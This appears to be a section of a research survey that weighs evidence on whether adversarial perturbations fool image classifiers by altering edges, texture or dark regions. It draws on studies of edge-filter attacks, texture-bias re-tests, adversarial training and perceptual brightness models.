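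The noise also differs from the edge map in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of edges. It has speckles instead of continuous lines, and it adds texture to smooth areas. Subtracting an upside-down edge map would be a better control, because it would change the same number of pixels by nearly the same amounts but would not line up with the image's edges. If the upright map fooled the networks more often than the upside-down one, its alignment with the edges would probably be the reason.

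### Learned filters that beat the edge filter

Warnecke and Rieck then replaced the Sobel filter with a filter k that they trained to fool a network. The attack adds the filter's output to the image, x′ = x + x ∗ k, where ∗ means sliding the filter over the image. Training adjusts the filter's weights to raise the network's loss and penalizes large weights to limit the change to the image.

These filters did much better. At a PSNR of 20, a 3 × 3 filter trained on 100 photographs raised the success rate on VGG from 27% to 56%. With 1,000 photographs, the success rate doubled on ResNet and tripled on Inception. The paper gives the overall range for 3 × 3 filters as 30% to 80% in one place and 45% to 94% in another.

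The filters also transferred to other networks. At 20 decibels, the filter trained on VGG did about as well on ResNet and Inception as the filters trained for them. At 30 decibels, where the change is about 8 levels, the ResNet filter was only about half as successful on VGG and Inception as the filters trained for those networks.

Warnecke and Rieck noticed that the filters resemble a standard filter, the Laplacian of Gaussian, but could not explain how they work. The weights may help explain this. In one colour channel of the ResNet filter, scaled so that the largest weight has size 1, the centre weight is −1. The four weights directly above, below and beside it are about 0.8, and the four corner weights are about −0.53.

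Compared with its output on a flat area, this learned filter's output differs by only about 10 at the vertical step from 100 to 140, but by about 126 on a checkerboard of single pixels with the same two values. The Sobel filter's response is 160 at the step and zero on the checkerboard. The learned filter therefore seems to act mostly on very fine texture and hardly at all on straight vertical edges.

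The wrong answers fit this reading. When Warnecke and Rieck used a 5 × 5 filter on ResNet at 30 decibels, 39% of the changed answers were "window screen", a fine mesh. "Spider web" and "harp" were also among the five most common. At 20 decibels, where the perturbation is stronger, the most common answer was "swing", so the mesh explanation may hold only for weaker perturbations. Either way, the success of the learned filters is poor evidence that edges are important, even though the research started from an edge filter.

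### Edge maps that survive an attack

Borji (2020), in *Shape Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, attacked a photograph of a giant panda in several ways and ran the Canny edge detector on the results. At small perturbation sizes, the edge map looked almost the same as before the attack, and a similar test with the Sobel filter gave the same impression. This suggests that ordinary attacks do not work by disrupting edges. The multi-step attack preserved the edges better than the one-step attack, although it is usually the stronger of the two.

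One panda is not much to go on, but Borji also collected numbers. For each of several datasets, Borji trained one network on ordinary images and another on their edge maps. Borji then ran the edge detector on attacked images and gave the new edge maps to the edge network. These are the accuracies for a 40-step attack with ε = 8:

| Images | Image network, clean | Image network, attacked | Edge network, clean | Edge network, attacked |
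|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and cats | 86% | 0% | 81% | 76% |
| Traffic signs | 96% | 19% | 94% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, ten classes) | 89% | 2% | 49% | 26% |
| Dog breeds | 90% | 0% | 75% | 25% |

On the dogs and cats, the attack took the image network's accuracy from 86% to zero, but the edge maps still contained nearly everything that the edge network used. On handwritten digits, the edge network still had 93% accuracy at ε = 64, when the image network was below 1%. This is what one would expect from the arithmetic, since a white digit on a black background has very large steps in brightness.

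In the other rows of the table, the edge maps clearly changed in ways that affected a network. Fur and clutter in dog photographs produce many responses near the cutoffs, and telling breeds apart may depend on this faint detail. Kansana and colleagues similarly found that, with ε at about 10, the perturbation was hardly visible in brain scans but much clearer in their Canny maps. So "almost intact" accurately describes little besides strong edges on plain backgrounds.

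The edge network's success may not be due to its use of edges, because a perturbation computed on one network may fail on another for unrelated reasons. In a separate test by Kansana and colleagues, perturbations computed on a small convolutional network fooled five other networks on at most 1% of brain scans, although all six networks used ordinary images.

Their main experiment compared networks trained on scans with networks trained on Canny edge maps. The edge-map networks were usually more robust. Under a one-step attack of about 4 levels, VGG16's accuracy fell from 85% to 22% on brain scans but only from 77% to 73% on edge maps. ResNet50 was an exception, ending at 67% on scans and 66% on edge maps. However, they appear to have attacked the edge networks by perturbing finished edge maps, so the experiment tests whether black-and-white line drawings are hard to attack and provides little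 evidence about what an attack does to the edges in a photograph.

The Canny detector is also hard to attack because its output is either black or white and provides no useful gradient. Borji replaced it with HED (Holistically-Nested Edge Detection), a neural network that gives every pixel a probability of lying on an edge. An attacker can compute gradients through HED, and with ε = 8 the attack completely fooled the classifier that used HED's edge maps. The same images mostly failed to fool a classifier that used Canny maps. An attacker who targets a neural edge detector can therefore change the edges it finds, though an ordinary attack may have no reason to.

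### Attacking the edge detector itself

Cosgrove and Yuille (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Edge Detection*, had already attacked HED directly. They used 200 photographs in which people had marked the boundaries, and scored the detector by its F-score, which combines the share of marked edges it finds with the share of its detections that are correct. An attack that tried to swap edges and non-edges cut the F-score from 0.775 to 0.312 with ten steps and ε = 16. At ε = 4, the F-score fell to 0.445.

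An attack designed only to remove edges was less effective, with an F-score of 0.573 at ε = 16. It usually failed on unmistakable edges, such as the high-contrast outline of a buffalo's leg. Boundaries that depend more on context, like the one between a mountain and the sky, were easier to suppress.

Cosgrove and Yuille then gave the perturbed images to ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which the attack had not used. The version that tried to create edges everywhere did the most damage. It cut VGG16's accuracy from 71% to 14% and that of ResNet-152, a much deeper network of a different design, from 78% to 44%. The version that tried to remove edges left the two networks at 26% and 53%, so false edges seem to harm them more than missing ones.

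To check that the amount of noise wasn't responsible, they shuffled the pixels of a very similar edge-creating perturbation. VGG16 scored 65% with the shuffled version and 16% with the original, so the pattern of the perturbation clearly matters. But the result can't show whether the false edges have to line up with anything in the photograph, because shuffling destroys the pattern altogether. The flipped control in the 2018 experiment keeps the pattern and only breaks its match with the image.

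It is also uncertain whether the perturbation works by changing edges that people can see. HED was initialized with VGG16's weights, so an attack on one may exploit features that both networks share. This explanation is weaker for the ResNets, which have no such link to HED. Texture probably plays a part too. A ResNet-50 trained partly on images with altered textures, to make it rely more on shape, kept 49% accuracy under the edge-creating attack, compared with 35% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

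The reverse experiment is more relevant to ordinary attacks. Cosgrove and Yuille attacked a ResNet-18 classifier on the 200 photographs and then ran HED on the results. They found no difference in HED's F-scores, although they had just shown that HED is easy to fool. The experiment used only one classifier, and attacks on classifiers transferred badly in general. Perturbations computed on VGG16, for example, lowered the ResNets' performance by no more than 5 percentage points. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks on classifiers routinely wreck an image's edges.

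### Where the gradient is large

Another approach is to measure where an attack puts its changes. The one-step attack changes nearly every pixel by ε, so edges that cover a tenth of the image receive about a tenth of the perturbation's squared size. The size of the gradient at each pixel is more informative because it shows which pixels affect the loss most.

*FineFool* (2018) claims that gradient-based perturbations concentrate near the target object, especially near its contour. Its evidence is a figure showing the perturbations magnified 255 times. It proposes that this happens because the rich texture around a contour keeps the gradient from fading as it passes back through a convolutional network.

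In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) correlated the logarithm of the loss gradient's size at each pixel with the logarithm of the Sobel edge strength there, using 10,000 ImageNet photographs. The average correlation was −0.44 for an ordinary Swin Transformer, a network that processes an image in patches, and +0.57 for an adversarially trained version. So in the ordinary network, the gradient tended to be larger in flat regions than on edges.

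The two findings are partly compatible. A gradient can be larger on a dog than on the lawn behind it, and still be larger on the smooth parts of the dog than on its outline. The findings also come from different networks. But measurements on 10,000 images are much better evidence than a magnified figure, and a correlation of −0.44 makes it unlikely that edges are the main weakness of that network. The correlation is moderate, so many edge pixels are still sensitive.

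Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also trained a network to have gradients that follow edges, without showing it any perturbed images. Its accuracy under a strong attack with ε = 4 was 35%, compared with zero for the ordinary network and 56% for the adversarially trained one. Two other ways of tying gradients to edges didn't work well, so the effect depends on the method used. Still, concentrating this network's sensitivity on edges made it harder to fool, which suggests that attacks don't succeed mainly because networks are too sensitive to edges.

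*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) reports a similar pattern in more recent work on detecting attacks. It measures the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, divided by the image's total squared brightness. In a clean photograph of peppers, the differences were mostly on the edges of objects. A one-step attack with ε = 16 left a nearly uniform pattern across the whole image and raised the ratio to between four and five times its original value. A 20-step attack roughly doubled the ratio, although it made the network more confident in its wrong answer. A smooth wave of the same height changed the ratio by about 1%. Corbino tested only this one image, so the numbers are only illustrative.

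In *FeatureLens*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers to detect attacked images from 51 measurements, including edge density. They used 3,000 attacked images for each type of attack. The measurements they singled out as most useful described the image's spatial frequencies and gradient directions, not edge density. However, the features that help detect a perturbation may not be the ones that fool the network.

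### Edges as a hiding place

Some perturbations are designed to lie mostly on edges, because people notice speckle in a clear sky more easily than in choppy water. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Bassett, Graves and Reilly, 2020) multiplies the limit on the perturbation's size at each pixel by a Sobel edge weight between 0 and 1. The weight is near zero where the image is smooth, so the attack can change almost nothing there. In a photograph of a submarine, the attack changed the water and left the sky nearly untouched, and the network then classified the image as "breakwater".

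On 100 images, this attack succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the same attack without the edge limit. One would not expect this drop if edges were the best place to attack. Bassett and colleagues accepted the lower success rate to make the changes harder to see. They estimated visibility with a program that predicts people's ratings of image quality, not with human viewers.

*Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* (2026) uses a softer version of the same idea. It first runs HED on the original image, then makes changes more expensive the further a pixel is from the nearest edge. The preference for changing a pixel at distance D is

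α = α_min + (1 − α_min) · exp(−D² / 2τ²)

where τ sets how quickly the preference fades. With α_min = 0.1 and τ = 3 pixels, it is 1 on the edge, about 0.65 three pixels away and close to 0.1 nine pixels away. The aim is to get smooth changes along boundaries instead of scattered noise. Someone who looked at the finished perturbation might conclude that the network is especially sensitive to edges, when the pattern comes largely from the penalty.

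Attack designers can also keep a perturbation away from the object's edges. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Deep Neural Networks from Image Boundary* (2023) describes an attack that starts at the image's outer border and widens the altered strip until the network's classification changes. The attack succeeded 95.2% of the time on average against six convolutional networks and a transformer, while changing less than 32% of the image. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, 32% is a frame about 20 pixels wide. A large object may extend into the frame, but in many photographs most of the object's outline will be further in.

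### Two claims about edges

Altering edges can fool a network. The edge attack by Warnecke and Rieck is the most direct evidence because it uses only the image's own edges, but it needs large changes and often fails. The attack on HED is far more damaging, but it is less certain that changed edges are the cause.

Most of the evidence is against the claim that ordinary attacks work by altering edges. Attacks can succeed while leaving strong edges intact, and in the one ordinary network where researchers measured the gradient over thousands of images, it was larger in flat regions. This evidence doesn't rule out a contribution from weak edges, which Canny maps omit and small perturbations can easily change.

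A more direct test would keep only the part of an ordinary perturbation that falls on edge pixels and compare its effect with that of the part on an equal number of other pixels. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* reports a related test on object outlines, which a later section covers. The edge experiments described here tested only networks, so whether edge strength affects people's choices is a question for the later human experiments.

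## Changing texture

Elsayed and colleagues thought that some of their perturbations worked by modifying texture. This is plausible because a perturbation too small to hide an object's outline can completely rearrange the fine pattern inside it. It also fits a well-known finding from the same year that networks classify objects mainly by texture, though later experiments cast doubt on that finding. And making a network rely less on texture often does little to protect it from attacks.

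### Counting neighbouring pixels

One standard measure of texture is the co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often each pair of pixel values occurs side by side. For horizontal neighbours, each entry is

C(i, j) = number of places where a pixel has value i and the pixel to its right has value j

The co-occurrence table for one colour channel has 256 × 256 entries, whatever the size of the image (*Holistic Image Manipulation Detection using Pixel Co-occurrence Matrices*, 2021).

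Suppose a strip of fur has the pixel values 100 100 108 108 100 100 108 108 and ends at a wall with a value of 200. An attacker with ε = 8 raises the second and sixth pixels by 8 and lowers the third and seventh by 8. The strip is now 100 108 100 108 100 108 100 108, and the seven pairs of neighbours within the fur have changed as follows:

| Left pixel, right pixel | Pairs before | Pairs after |
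|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 2 | 0 |
| 100, 108 | 2 | 4 |
| 108, 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 108, 108 | 2 | 0 |

The strip still has four pixels of each value, so its average brightness and root-mean-square contrast are unchanged. The outline is also unchanged, with a step of 92 levels between the last fur pixel and the wall. But the stripes are half as wide, and the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels has risen from 27 to 64.

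The attacker has to repeat the change across many pixels to get this effect. Altering one pixel affects only two horizontal pairs, which hardly matters in a large region. Altering half the pixels, as here, affects six pairs out of seven. Random noise also changes most pairs, so a changed co-occurrence matrix shows that something has disturbed the texture, but not that the disturbance fooled a network. The matrices may still help detect attacks. *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2021) describes a detector that takes six of them as input, a horizontal and a vertical one for each colour channel.

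The Gram matrix measures texture through the responses of a network's filters instead of the pixel values. If F(i, k) is the response of filter i at position k, then

G(i, j) = Σₖ F(i, k) · F(j, k)

An entry in the Gram matrix is large when two filters respond strongly in the same places. Suppose one filter responds to stripes and another to the colour orange. If both have the responses 1 0 1 0 at four positions, the stripes are orange and the entry is 2. If the orange filter's responses are 0 1 0 1 instead, the entry is 0. Moving the orange stripes to another part of the image doesn't change the entry, because it is a sum over all positions. The matrix therefore describes which patterns occur together but not where they are, so it represents fur reasonably well but a cat's outline poorly.

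### Cats with elephant skin

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people and networks classify images by shape or texture when the two conflict. The study used style transfer, which repaints one image with the texture of another, usually by matching Gram matrices. One of the resulting images has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard ResNet-50 classified it as an Indian elephant with 64% probability.

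The full set had 1,280 images, made from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures in 16 categories. The textures included animal skins and, for manufactured objects, many copies of the object side by side, such as rows of bottles. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, then a noise mask, and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The instructions did not mention shape or texture and said there was no right answer.

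Counting only answers that matched an image's shape or texture category, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

They also showed that the network's design did not fix the preference for texture. After they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, texture no longer helped to predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted photographs chose the shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. A modified network that can only use patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the correct class among its top five guesses 70% of the time on ordinary ImageNet, but only 10% of the time on the repainted version. Ordinary photographs evidently contain enough local detail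 for a network to do fairly well without looking at whole objects. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that less drastic changes to training also affect the preference for texture. Colour distortion, noise and blur reduce it, while random cropping increases it.

### Two re-tests

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, made three criticisms of the 2018 images and procedure. The transferred textures also carried colour and bits of outline. The textures filled the background as well as the object, which favours texture in a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. The icons participants clicked were silhouettes, which may have led unsure participants to choose shape.

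Burgert and colleagues weakened one kind of information at a time, instead of using conflicting images, and measured how much accuracy was left. They used 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. To disrupt overall shape, they cut each image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, such as the parts of an animal's face. To suppress texture, they used a bilateral filter, which averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar value and so smooths fur while mostly keeping edges. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

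Twenty people took part, each seeing only one version of any photograph, for a fifth of a second. They chose from written category names instead of icons. The team tested 12 networks on the same images. These are some of the results, as a percentage of each one's accuracy on the original photographs:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
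| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP (a transformer trained on images with captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was smoothed. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape, and that the results of the 2018 experiment may reflect this reliance rather than a preference for texture.

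However, the shuffle was a stronger manipulation than the bilateral filter. In the team's measurements on ImageNet photographs, the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the original shape score, while the filter left about 52% of the texture score. A filter that removed more texture would presumably have reduced accuracy more. The team also notes that shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces. The results still suggest that the basic ResNet-50 depends on texture more than people do, because it lost a fifth of its accuracy when texture was smoothed, compared with a fiftieth for people.

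A second re-test supports part of the criticism. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the 2018 images. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, so many of the textures, such as elephant skin and clock, were probably not recognisable.

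Kim and colleagues made 6,000 new images that show either a shape or a texture but never both. They scored a network by how high it ranked the correct class, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. On this test, texture accounted for 0.49 of ResNet-50's combined score for shape and texture, so the network did about equally well on both. On the 2018 images, its texture preference was 0.77. But the new shapes and textures come from different classes, such as clocks for shape and strawberries for texture, and a different choice of classes could have changed the result.

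The claim that convolutional networks classify mainly by texture now seems too strong. They do use texture more than people do, but whether this makes them easy to attack is still an open question.

### Texture and adversarial training

If attacks succeed because networks rely on texture, networks that resist attacks should rely on it less. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that they do. They trained versions of ResNet-18 in different ways on two photograph collections, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet, and tested them on photographs repainted in the style of paintings. They also attacked the original photographs with a 40-step attack at ε = 8. The repainted scores below count only photographs that the network classified correctly before repainting:

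| Training | Caltech-256, attacked | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny ImageNet, attacked | Tiny ImageNet, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 17% | 0% | 7% |
| Ordinary, under-trained | 0% | 10% | 0% | 7% |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 2% | 22% | 0% | 18% |
| Adversarial, ε = 4 | 20% | 21% | 7% | 21% |
| Adversarial, ε = 8 | 31% | 20% | 14% | 19% |

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean photographs, so Zhang and Zhu also tested an under-trained ordinary network with similarly low accuracy. It did no better on repainted photographs than the fully trained ordinary network, which rules out low accuracy as the explanation for the adversarially trained network's better results.

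Two other tests led to the same conclusion. When Zhang and Zhu pushed every pixel towards black or white, which removes much of the texture but keeps the contours, the adversarially trained networks classified the images better than the ordinary one. When they cut photographs into pieces and shuffled them, which keeps texture but destroys shape, the adversarially trained networks generally did worse.

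But the table also shows that resistance to attacks and independence from texture do not rise together. Training at ε = 1 brought nearly all of the improvement on repainted photographs but almost no protection at ε = 8. That network may well resist smaller attacks, so a network trained on one-step attacks of size 8 is better evidence that reducing reliance on texture is not enough to stop an attack. On Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy on repainted photographs was 15%, twice that of the ordinary network, but the 40-step attack of the same size reduced the network's accuracy to practically zero.

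Zhang and Zhu found another exception in networks trained against attacks that bend an image slightly instead of changing its pixel values. These networks were about as easy to fool with ordinary perturbations as standard networks were. Maps of the pixels they were most sensitive to also looked quite different from the maps for networks trained on ordinary perturbations, where the sensitive pixels mostly traced the contours of objects.

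Adversarial training may reduce the use of texture only as a side effect. A network that learns to ignore small pixel changes will tend to ignore fine detail, and much of texture is fine detail. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) supports this explanation. It found that robust networks are more biased towards shape than ordinary ones, but that their individual hidden units are not strongly tuned to either shape or texture. The robust networks' filters are smoother and block pixel-level noise.

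Kim and colleagues dispute that adversarial training changes the preference at all. In 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s, they found a highly significant shift towards shape on the 2018 images but no significant shift on their own images (p = 0.489). A network's preference for shape on the 2018 images can rise because it has become worse at recognising textures. But the null result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the team had assumed in advance that adversarial training should not affect the preference, and they took the match with this assumption as a sign that their test works.

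### Does relying on shape protect a network?

A more direct approach is to make networks rely on shape without adversarial training and then attack them. The repainted photographs from the 2018 experiment can be used to train such networks. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted ImageNet photographs was more accurate under attack than one trained only on ordinary photographs, at several perturbation sizes. However, the attack took only three steps, and networks that survive a weak attack often fail against a longer one.

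Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Robustness of Texture and Shape-Biased Models*, tested networks with different amounts of shape-based training against universal perturbations, which are single patterns that fool a network on many images. The networks that relied more on shape were not much harder to fool. Groups that combined shape-reliant and texture-reliant networks were harder to fool, perhaps because it is difficult for one pattern to fool both kinds at once.

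In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) made the broadest comparison, using 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. They measured shape preference with the 2018 images and robustness with a multi-step attack. Among the networks without adversarial training, shape preference and robustness were not significantly correlated. Among the adversarially trained networks, the most robust chose shape and texture about equally often, and those with a stronger preference for either were easier to fool. Someone who compared only a standard network with a robust one would see shape preference and robustness rise together and could easily conclude that one causes the other.

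One training method, however, increased both a network's reliance on shape and its accuracy under attack. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on images that imitated the development of human sight. The photographs were at first blurred, pale and low in contrast, like a newborn's view, and gradually became as clear as an adult's. With one version of this schedule, ResNet-50's share of shape choices rose from 34% to 83%. At the highest attack strength tested, its accuracy rose from 17% to 40% under a one-step attack and from 11% to 39% under a multi-step attack.

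These are large gains for a method that uses no perturbed images. However, the multi-step attack was probably fairly mild, because the ordinary network still classified 11% of images correctly under it, while the ordinary networks in Zhang and Zhu's experiments fell to about zero. In Lu and colleagues' own comparison, adversarially trained networks did well against the same kinds of gradient attack, though they did worse on several types of random noise.

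The gains may also have little to do with shape. When Lu and colleagues tested the three parts of the schedule separately, the contrast part contributed most to both shape preference and robustness. It splits each training image into spatial frequencies and deletes the weak ones. Adversarial perturbations are also weak signals, so a network that has learned to classify images without weak signals might resist them whether or not it has learned to use shape. *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness* (2024) argues similarly that a training method can increase both shape preference and robustness to natural distortions, such as frost, without one causing the other.

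### Images that only the network recognises

In an ordinary attack the image stays recognisable and the network's answer changes. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, studied the reverse case, in which the image changes until people can't recognise it but the network's answer stays the same. The perturbation has a minimum size instead of a maximum:

‖x′ − x‖₂ ≥ ε and f(x′) = y

where f(x′) is the network's answer and y the correct class. Each step of the attack lowers the loss for the correct class. If the image is then too close to the original, the program pushes it back out to the required distance.

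Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, whose photographs are only 32 × 32 pixels, and a ResNet-18. Borji compared each perturbed image with its original in two ways. Texture similarity compares statistics from their co-occurrence matrices, with 1 meaning no change and 0 meaning that the two sets are unrelated. Edge preservation compares their Canny edge maps with an F-score. The recognisers were VGG-11, a convolutional network that the attack had not used, and five people, who could also answer "cannot tell". Sizes are L2 lengths on the 0 to 1 scale, so a size of 5 is a root-mean-square change of about 23 levels and a size of 16 is about 74:

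| Size | Texture similarity | Edge preservation | People correct | VGG-11 correct | ResNet-18 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 88% | 97% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 63% | 80% | 100% |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 37% | 64% | 100% |
| 16 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 8% | 49% | 100% |

On the clean photographs, people were right 85% of the time and VGG-11 93%. Borji rightly calls the human part a pilot, since each human figure in the table is based on only 12 to 23 answers. Still, a fall from 88% to 8% is too large to be due to chance. At the largest size, people answered "cannot tell" 83% of the time.

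Borji concluded that the attack destroys texture much faster than edges. The texture result depends on the measure, because a similarity based on Gram matrices stayed near 1 throughout. Borji attributes this to the images' overall colour, which dominates the Gram matrix. The strip of fur shows how this can happen. A filter that copies each pixel's brightness has a Gram entry of 86,656 both before and after the attack, while the entry for a filter that takes the difference between neighbouring pixels rises from 192 to 448. The second entry more than doubles but is too small compared with the first to affect the similarity noticeably.

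The edge scores also don't show for certain how much of the original edge structure remained. Perturbed images full of coloured noise will have edges nearly everywhere, and some will coincide with the original edges by chance. If two unrelated maps each mark 30% of the pixels, their expected F-score is about 0.30, close to the 0.31 that Borji measured at the largest size. A classifier trained on edge maps got only 19% right at size 5 and 11% at size 16, when guessing would give 10%.

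At size 5 the texture statistics no longer had a measurable relation to the originals, yet VGG-11 was right 80% of the time and people 63%. A photograph can therefore lose its original texture, as this measure defines it, and still be recognisable, even to another convolutional network. A vision transformer did worse than VGG-11 at every size from 2.5 up, even after an adjustment for its lower accuracy on clean photographs. Borji had also expected the transformer to make better use of the remaining edges, because this type of network is thought to rely more on shape.

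To test whether the size of the change alone was responsible, Borji added random noise of the same L2 length to the same photographs. At size 5, the noise cut VGG-11's accuracy to 20%, while the attack left it at 80%. People seemed to do about equally badly with both, but the sample was small. On larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, however, the attack did more damage than the noise at the largest size, where CLIP recognised 33% of the attacked images and 61% of the noisy ones. Texture similarity fell to zero there too, and edge preservation fell to about 0.21.

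The attack was designed to keep ResNet-18's answer the same, so the network's perfect score does not show that it normally ignores both texture and edges. The attack added whatever patterns raised the score for the correct class, and these could replace the evidence that the original texture had provided. An adversarially trained network that was 45% accurate under an ordinary attack also kept its original answer on all of the reverse-attack images, even though such networks usually rely less on texture.

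## Dark regions, brightness and contrast

Elsayed and colleagues thought some of their perturbations took advantage of dark regions, where a small change in pixel values can look larger. This claim about human vision is plausible for a dim room like the one they used, but the formulas engineers use to hide changes in images follow nearly the opposite rule. Nobody seems to have tested whether dark regions make a network easier to fool.

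### Weber's law on a screen

According to Weber's law, the smallest change in light intensity that people can notice is a roughly constant fraction of the original intensity. Someone who can just tell 102 units of light from 100 would need 204 to notice a change from 200. *A Perceptually Inspired Variational Framework for Color Enhancement* (2025) describes the usual experiment, in which a brief pulse of light of intensity I₁ appears on a uniform background of intensity I₀. Under the law, the Weber contrast, (I₁ − I₀) / I₀, is constant for pulses that people can just see. The law is imperfect, but it holds over a range of intensities comparable to that of most electronic imaging systems.

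Intensity here means physical light, which is not proportional to pixel value. A standard (sRGB) screen divides the pixel value by 255 to get V and then emits this fraction of its maximum light:

light = ((V + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

Below a pixel value of about 10, the formula is V / 12.92 instead. With the 2018 settings, a dark pixel could go from 40 to 72 and a bright one from 180 to 212:

| Pixel value | V | (V + 0.055) / 1.055 | Light, as a share of the maximum |
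|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.157 | 0.201 | 2.12% |
| 72 | 0.282 | 0.320 | 6.48% |
| 180 | 0.706 | 0.721 | 45.64% |
| 212 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 65.84% |

The light from the dark pixel roughly triples, while that from the bright pixel rises by 44%. In absolute terms, the bright pixel's increase is 4.6 times as large (20.2% of the maximum, compared with 4.4%). The dark change looks larger only if people judge light by ratios.

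The exact screen curve makes little difference. *Adapting Pretrained Networks for Image Quality Assessment on High Dynamic Range* (2024) also gives a simpler curve, V to the power 2.2. With that curve, the dark pixel's light rises 3.6-fold and the bright pixel's rises by 43%.

Strictly speaking, Weber's law is about changes that people can only just see, and both of these are much larger. Fechner extended it by assuming that each just noticeable step adds the same amount to the sensation. The sensation S then grows with the logarithm of the intensity I:

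S = k · ln(I) + C

where k and C are constants. By this formula, the dark change should look about three times as large as the bright one. Experiments broadly support the shape of the curve. *Image Statistics Predict the Sensitivity of Perceptual Quality Metrics* (2023) describes one in which people adjusted a patch of light in equal-looking steps. Their response rose sharply at low intensities and levelled off at high ones.

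### What the network receives

A network receives pixel values, not light, so adding 32 to a pixel changes the input by 32 whether the pixel started at 40 or 180. Adding 32 to every pixel under a first-layer filter changes the filter's weighted sum by 32 times the total of its weights, again regardless of the starting values.

Later steps can still treat dark and bright regions differently. Suppose a filter's sum is −50 in a shadow and −10 in a bright area, and the perturbation adds 32 to both. The sums become −18 and 22. If the network replaces negative results with zero, only the change in the bright area reaches the next layer. With other weights, only the change in the shadow could reach it.

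There is also little evidence that networks judge brightness by ratios. *MindSet* (2024), a set of psychological tests for networks, cites an earlier study of VGG-16 that found an effect like Weber's law for line length but no reliable effect of this kind for image intensity.

### The opposite rule in image coding

Engineers who compress images or hide watermarks in them need to know how far they can change a pixel before anyone notices. This limit is called the just noticeable difference (JND). Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, uses a JND model based on work by Chou and Li from 1995. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *GreedyFool*, give the part of it that depends on brightness:

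T(B) = 17 · (1 − √(B / 127)) + 3  if B ≤ 127

T(B) = 3 · (B − 127) / 128 + 3  if B > 127

T is the largest change, in pixel levels, that should go unnoticed, and B is the brightness around the pixel. Fernandez averages a small patch to get B, while Liu and colleagues take the brightest of the pixel and its eight neighbours. Fernandez leaves the "+ 3" out of the first line, as do Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) in *Perception Improvement for Free*. This is probably a mistake, because T would then fall to almost zero when B is just below 127 and jump to 3 when B is just above it.

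The third column below converts the limit into light with the sRGB formula, and the last compares it with the 2018 perturbations:

| Surrounding pixel value | Limit T, in levels | Increase in light at the limit | 32 levels as a multiple of T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | from none to 0.7% of the maximum | 1.6 |
| 40 | 10.5 | 53% | 3.1 |
| 127 | 3 | 5% | 10.7 |
| 180 | 4.2 | 5% | 7.5 |
| 215 | 5.1 | 5% | 6.3 |

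By this model, a change of 32 levels should be easier to see at 180 than at 40, which contradicts the dark-region claim. But from mid-grey upwards, the limit corresponds to a nearly constant 5% increase in light, consistent with Weber's law, so the two rules disagree only in the darker half of the range.

### Room light and the eye

Part of the explanation is that pixel levels near black are very small steps of light. On an sRGB screen, going from 0 to 1 adds about 0.03% of the maximum, and going from 127 to 128 adds about twelve times as much. If people need some fixed minimum of extra light to notice a change, they will need many more pixel levels near black. A generalised form of Weber's law, which *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) uses as its starting point, includes such a minimum:

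JND(X) = kX + ΔXₛ

X is the signal strength, k is Weber's constant fraction, and ΔXₛ is a constant that matters mainly when the signal is weak.

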